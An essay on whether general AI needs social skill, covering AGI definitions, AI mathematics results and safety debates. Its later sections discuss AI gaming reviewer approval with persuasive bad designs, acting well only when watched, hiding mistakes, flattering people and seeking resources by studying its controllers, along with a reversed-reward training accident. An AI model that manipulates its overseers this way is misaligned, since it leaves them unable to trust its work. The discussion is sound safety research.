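Mark Gubrud first wrote about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He meant systems that could be used for almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently came up with the term in 2001 for the title of a book about systems that can solve many kinds of complex problem and learn to solve new ones. A system that couldn't negotiate would fail Gubrud's definition but might meet the book's.

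Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties to make it measurable. Eight are building blocks, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of those building blocks.

In this framework, social cognition includes social perception, which means interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. It also includes theory of mind and the social skills of following norms, cooperating, negotiating, deceiving and persuading. The paper notes that deception and persuasion could count as harmful abilities. The framework separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, so a system could have these abilities without using them. The framework doesn't name status or alliances, but it would be hard to negotiate in a group without understanding them.

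Under the framework, testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate what share of the people the system beats. A system that lags behind people in any one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence, so brilliant mathematics can't make up for poor social cognition. But the framework ignores how a system gets its results, so it requires AI to "replicate" human performance, not human mechanisms or motives.

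Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects performance in real work. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*. They list social cognition among the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offer prizes for new tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides general intelligence into ten parts, none of them social. It puts theory of mind under "on-the-spot reasoning", along with deduction, induction, planning and working out unstated rules from feedback. Each part is worth 10% of the total score, so a system with no theory of mind could still score above 90%, though the definition requires 100% for AGI. Speed on simple tasks, including reaction time, is a part of its own and so counts for more than theory of mind.

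Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten parts of their definition from a theory that psychologists developed by analysing a century of cognitive tests. People usually take those tests alone, which may be why social skill is nearly absent from the definition. It gives some credit for knowing about social science and culture, but someone can know a lot about both and still handle a meeting very badly.

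The choice of test can matter as much as the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-4 scored 0% for reasoning, a category that included theory of mind, although Strachan and colleagues had found that the model recognised false beliefs about as well as people did.

### Four jobs

It is more informative to ask which jobs an AI could do without predicting people.

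| Job | What decides whether it succeeds | What it requires knowing about people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether every step is valid | Nothing, once somebody has stated the theorem |
| Running a laboratory | Mostly measurements | Whether staff follow procedures and admit mistakes |
| Managing staff | How people respond over months | Who will resent a decision, who listens to whom and who might leave |
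| Negotiating | Whether the other side agrees | What they want, what they would accept and whom they answer to |

Proving a theorem comes closest to a purely non-social task. If someone writes the statement in a formal language, a computer can check a proposed proof without relying on anyone's opinion. Other people matter only when someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving or explain a proof.

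In a laboratory, social skill is useful but partly replaceable. An AI can choose experiments and interpret readings with little knowledge of people. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without any information about the biologists who will use its predictions. But a technician who has contaminated a sample may not want to tell the boss, and an AI director that doesn't anticipate this will treat bad data as good. The AI could compensate by repeating experiments or having the equipment record every step.

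The social part of a job can still limit how much AI speeds up the whole job. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 20 days of dealing with people, such as persuading a hospital to share its samples. An AI that does everything else ten times as fast would shorten the project to 28 days. Even if the AI did everything else instantly, the project would take 20 days, so it can't go more than five times as fast unless the social part gets shorter.

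Whether a management decision is good depends largely on how people respond to it. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to lead a project. An AI manager that compares their records may correctly pick Ben as the better engineer, but fail to predict that Ana's ally Carla will stop answering Ben's emails. Some management tasks, like drawing up rotas, are simpler. The AI could also ask staff how they would feel about a decision, but they don't always tell their manager the truth.

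Negotiation seems to need social prediction most of all, though a rule can sometimes replace that prediction. In one kind of auction, buyers submit secret bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a machine is worth £10,000 to an AI buyer. If the AI bids £9,000 and wins, it pays the same as it would have after bidding £10,000, but it risks losing to someone who bids £9,500. Bidding £11,000 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between £10,000 and £11,000, and then the AI pays more than the machine is worth to it. The AI should therefore bid £10,000, whatever it expects its rivals to bid.

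An AI selling the machine would have a harder task, because the bidders might secretly agree to keep their bids low. To notice this, the AI has to work out who is allied with whom. Most negotiations also lack such a convenient rule.

An AI could leave the social parts of any of these jobs to a human colleague. This might work very well in practice, but then the general ability belongs to the pair, not to the AI alone.

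### What the mathematical proofs show

AI's results in mathematics show how far a system can get on problems that aren't social. In October 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most needed a general argument. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

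On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing arguments that a computer can check. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several proof-checkers had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

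Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether this result is the beginning of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. If it is, AI seems to have reached that level in mathematics well before reaching it in social ability. Other leading models tested in 2026 were still poor at recognising which of two film characters had more power. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but a system evidently doesn't have to master social reasoning before it can do mathematics that no human had managed.

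Explaining a proof is another matter. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. It came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". To explain something well, a writer has to work out what readers already know and where they will get lost, which takes some theory of mind. (The length of the argument was presumably a large part of the problem too.)

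How much this matters depends on who will use the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do many new things with them. Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. If they are, an AI mathematician would have less need to explain itself to anyone.

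These models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so none of this shows that mathematical ability can develop without social knowledge. In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier result that Claude had found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It had apparently learned mathematicians' customs along with their mathematics. Anthropic also presents the result as an extension of mathematicians' ideas, so the mathematics itself relied heavily on human work.

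The social knowledge may have done nothing for the proofs, or it may have helped indirectly. To predict the next line of a textbook, a model may have to work out what the author assumes, and the same skill might help it find a gap in an argument. The small model that Sahin and colleagues studied tracked outdated beliefs largely with general-purpose parts, so stories about people might train parts that are also useful for mathematics. If so, removing the stories might not matter much, since computer code could train the same parts.

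An experiment could separate these possibilities by training four systems of the same design with the same amount of computing:

| System | Training material |
|---|---|
| Full | Ordinary human text, including mathematics |
| Social text removed | The same text without passages about people's thoughts, ranks and relationships |
| Other text removed | The same text without an equal quantity of passages on, say, plants, weather and machinery |
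| No human text | Formal mathematics and puzzles generated by a program |

In later training, a proof-checker rather than human raters would reward all four systems, because human ratings would teach them about the raters. The most important comparison is between the system trained without social text and the one trained without an equal amount of other text. If they prove new theorems equally well, social knowledge contributes little to mathematics. If the one without social text does worse, something in the social text was helping.

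Training a system without human text would test whether a machine needs people's writing. The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go has simple rules and a clear winner, and the same method may not produce a system that can do most mental work.

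It would be hard to remove every trace of people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Mathematicians also write phrases like "it is easy to see", from which a model could learn something about what they expect of their readers. The experimenters would therefore also have to test the systems' social abilities. If the system trained without social text still passed, that would show only that the filter had failed. Results from small models also might not hold for large ones.

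### Does intelligence need company?

Perhaps a finished AI could do without social skill but could not have become intelligent without other agents around. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hold roughly this view, and their argument starts from the limits of a fixed collection of data. Their example is the double-slit experiment, which showed light behaving like a wave and later helped to inspire quantum physics. They argue that an algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result, however large the algorithm was.

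A system can get new data by acting and seeing what happens. But in a small, unchanging world, it soon finds something that works and keeps doing it, so it stops seeing anything new. Programmers can reward it for exploring, but then it has to divide its effort between exploring and getting better at what it already does. Someone also has to decide what kinds of exploration to reward.

Other agents can solve this problem because they keep changing the world. When gazelles get faster, cheetahs face a new challenge that nobody had to design. The same process lets a game-playing program improve by playing against copies of itself, which are always about as good as it is.

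Evenly matched opponents are useful for learning because the results of their games are hard to predict. Under the Elo formula, a beginner rated 1,600 points below a grandmaster has about one chance in 10,000 of winning, so the result carries about 0.0015 bits of information on average. The result of a game against an equal carries 1 bit, nearly 700 times as much. A beginner-level program that learned only from wins and losses against the grandmaster would therefore have almost nothing to learn from.

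Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe limits to each social process. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and their games stop producing anything new. Copying spreads good ideas, but it can also discourage people from coming up with them, because copying takes less effort than inventing. When individuals join into tightly coordinated groups, as cells did in bodies, the individuals tend to become simpler. The researchers propose that these processes are more likely to produce lasting innovation in combination, as they did in human culture, but they say that each has so far had only partial success in AI.

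But new problems can also come from sources other than rivals. The surprising result of Thomas Young's double-slit experiment came from how light behaves. Mathematics also supplies new problems, since each proof suggests further questions, and a proof-checker can judge the answers. OpenAI's release covered fewer than a tenth of the problems the company had posed to its model. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues themselves mention programs that make an environment harder as the learner improves. They could fairly reply that Young knew what to test because of a long argument among scientists, and that mathematicians decided which of OpenAI's problems were interesting.

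Even if learning does require other agents, they need not be human. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself, and it learned nothing about prestige or who might side with whom. An AI trained with copies of itself might become very good at predicting only those copies. The developmental argument is therefore a fairly good reason to train AI systems together, but a weak reason to think that a general AI must understand the social relations among people in an office.

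### Leaving people out on purpose

Some safety researchers would prefer that a powerful AI work without a model of humans, if it could. Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason is that people could more easily check the AI's work.

They imagine asking an AI to design the public transport for a new city. The developers first run it on data from an invented city, then on stranger ones to see whether it copes with unusual conditions. The designs look sensible and come with arguments and statistics. Should the developers use the system for the real city?

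Kumar and Garrabrant think this depends on what the AI knows about people. If it knows about transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers approve of, the design may look good only because the AI has worked out how to impress them.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that half the designs each kind of AI produces are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. When the AI knows nothing about people, reviewers also mistakenly approve 20% of its bad designs. The chance that an approved design is good is then

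0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%

An AI with a human model might make its bad designs so persuasive that reviewers approve 80% of them. The chance would then be

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%

The reviewers' approval would therefore tell the developers almost nothing, since they already knew that half the designs were good.

However, an AI that understands people may also design better transport for them. If 80% of its designs were good instead of 50%, an approved one would again have an 82% chance of being good, even though its bad designs were just as persuasive. The argument therefore depends on whether knowledge of people does more to improve the designs or to make bad ones look good.

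The developers would struggle to teach the AI about passengers without also teaching it about reviewers, because a system that can predict how passengers feel about a 20-minute wait can also predict, to some extent, how a reviewer will react to a chart of waiting times. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it would be difficult to specify this task without modelling people at all. A commenter on their essay added that transport is an unusually easy case, because travel times and reliability measure much of what makes a system good. There is no comparable measure of whether a manager treats staff fairly.

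Leaving out human models wouldn't completely solve the problem. If developers keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the system, they may end up with one whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure toward hidden mistakes is weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval every time it produces a design.

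They also worry about ordinary bugs, because a faulty system can do more harm if it has learned what people care about. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A coding mistake reversed the reward but left the model able to write normal sentences. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. A system that had learned nothing about people's preferences could still have gone wrong, but it would have been unlikely to produce exactly what raters had been told to mark down.

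Some of the other worries are more speculative. An AI that models people in enough detail might, for instance, create something that can suffer.

### What oversight teaches

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that an AI with a model of humans is closer to being able to manipulate them. But he thinks avoiding such models would make AI much less useful.

Shah argues that a system must know a lot about what people want in order to do it. Each yes-or-no fact about their wishes can halve the number of actions the system might take. Twenty such facts are enough to pick one option out of about a million, while ten would leave about a thousand. The most useful systems will therefore be those that learn the most about what people want, and a system that knows this very well already understands people.

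This argument is convincing for a personal assistant, but much less so for a theorem-prover, because the theorem statement already specifies what counts as success. Shah accepts that tools with such formal specifications might be an exception, but expects their usefulness to be limited.

Shah and Garrabrant discussed the question again in 2021. Shah first argued that what an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on who trains it. A system trained to do physics would then have little reason to learn about people. Garrabrant replied that the trainers also oversee the work, which teaches the system about them whatever the task is.

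Shah accepted the point and made it more precise. If trainers reward a physics system only for correct answers, it may learn very little about people. But if they also judge *how* it reached an answer, it will learn what kinds of reasoning people find acceptable. Shah guessed that this might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, but increase what a sales system learns by only about 1%, because a sales system has to learn about people anyway. He made up the numbers, but the contrast between the two systems seems right.

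This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to keep an AI ignorant of people. Judging its reasoning teaches it about them, but without that judgment it may develop ways of reasoning they can't follow. Garrabrant wasn't sure which was more dangerous, and thought researchers should study both because the risks are so different in kind.

By then Garrabrant's main reason for wanting to leave out human models had changed. It may be possible to look inside a system and check that it isn't thinking about people at all. If it has to think about people to do its job, overseers must tell whether it is trying to help them or manipulate them, which is much harder. Shah agreed that this would be harder, but was more optimistic that overseers could do it.

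Shah also doubted that an AI restricted to science would stay ignorant of people. He thought it might well be safer than other kinds while it was only somewhat more capable than humans. But a far more capable one with its own goals might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who controlled them. It could learn about those people quickly, and its developers would have done nothing to make it care about them.

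The last question is whether anyone would build such a system. Garrabrant hoped that an AI which only did science might invent something that made the world safer, such as better brain scanning, but had no detailed plan for this. Shah expected developers to use human feedback because it is much easier than writing down exactly what they want. Developers have done so, and today's leading models learn from both human text and human judgements. Doing without these still seems reasonable for specialised tools like AlphaFold, but for a general AI it would mean giving up the method that has worked best so far.

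### Giving AI a wish for approval

Steven Byrnes is exploring nearly the opposite approach, in which an AI would understand people and also care what they think. He calls the human version of this drive "Approval Reward". In his example from *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, someone talking to Zoe feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset. Later, just imagining her reaction produces the same feeling. This is why people take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching.

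Developers can't get the same result just by praising good behaviour. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to *notice* it following the rules, and would break them when it could get away with it. The human drive works differently because it responds to a person's own thoughts. People want to have desires that would impress their friends and heroes if those friends and heroes could read their minds.

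Whether AI will have anything like this drive may depend on how developers build it. Language models imitate people who have it, so they already act somewhat as if they had it. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour will survive as the models become more capable, and Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to general AI. He expects general AI to come from agents that learn mainly from rewards. Those agents won't have the drive unless programmers deliberately include it, and nobody yet knows how. Even a good copy of the drive might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society.

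The drive doesn't seem necessary for intelligence. Byrnes thinks it helps people carry out long plans, because someone saving for a car feels proud of saving now and doesn't have to wait three months for a reward. But he expects an AI without it to plan perfectly well by working out which actions lead to the future it prefers. He worries that such an AI would treat people as another mechanism to exploit, much as people treat a car engine.

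Predicting status and wanting it are therefore separate design choices with different risks. An AI could prove theorems without doing either. One that predicts status well but doesn't want it could be an excellent adviser to the newcomer in the supplier meeting, but also an excellent manipulator if the five colleagues stood in the way of some other goal it had. An AI that wants approval but reads people badly might flatter the budget-holder when everyone else can see that honesty would work better.

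Byrnes's approach conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's, because an AI can't care what Zoe would think without some idea of what she would think. It also seems to make their transport problem worse, since this AI would *want* the reviewers to like its design. But if the drive worked as Byrnes describes, the AI would be ashamed of a design that only looked good, even if the reviewers could never find out. An AI that only wanted good reviews wouldn't have this reason to avoid such a design.

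Human experience is only partly reassuring about this. According to Byrnes, the same drive makes people seek credit, avoid blame and compete for status. An AI that inherited all these tendencies might hide its mistakes from the people whose good opinion it valued most. People who want to think well of themselves also sometimes overrate their own work, like the students who became more confident about their test results before trying to impress others. A transport designer with the same weakness could sincerely recommend a bad design.
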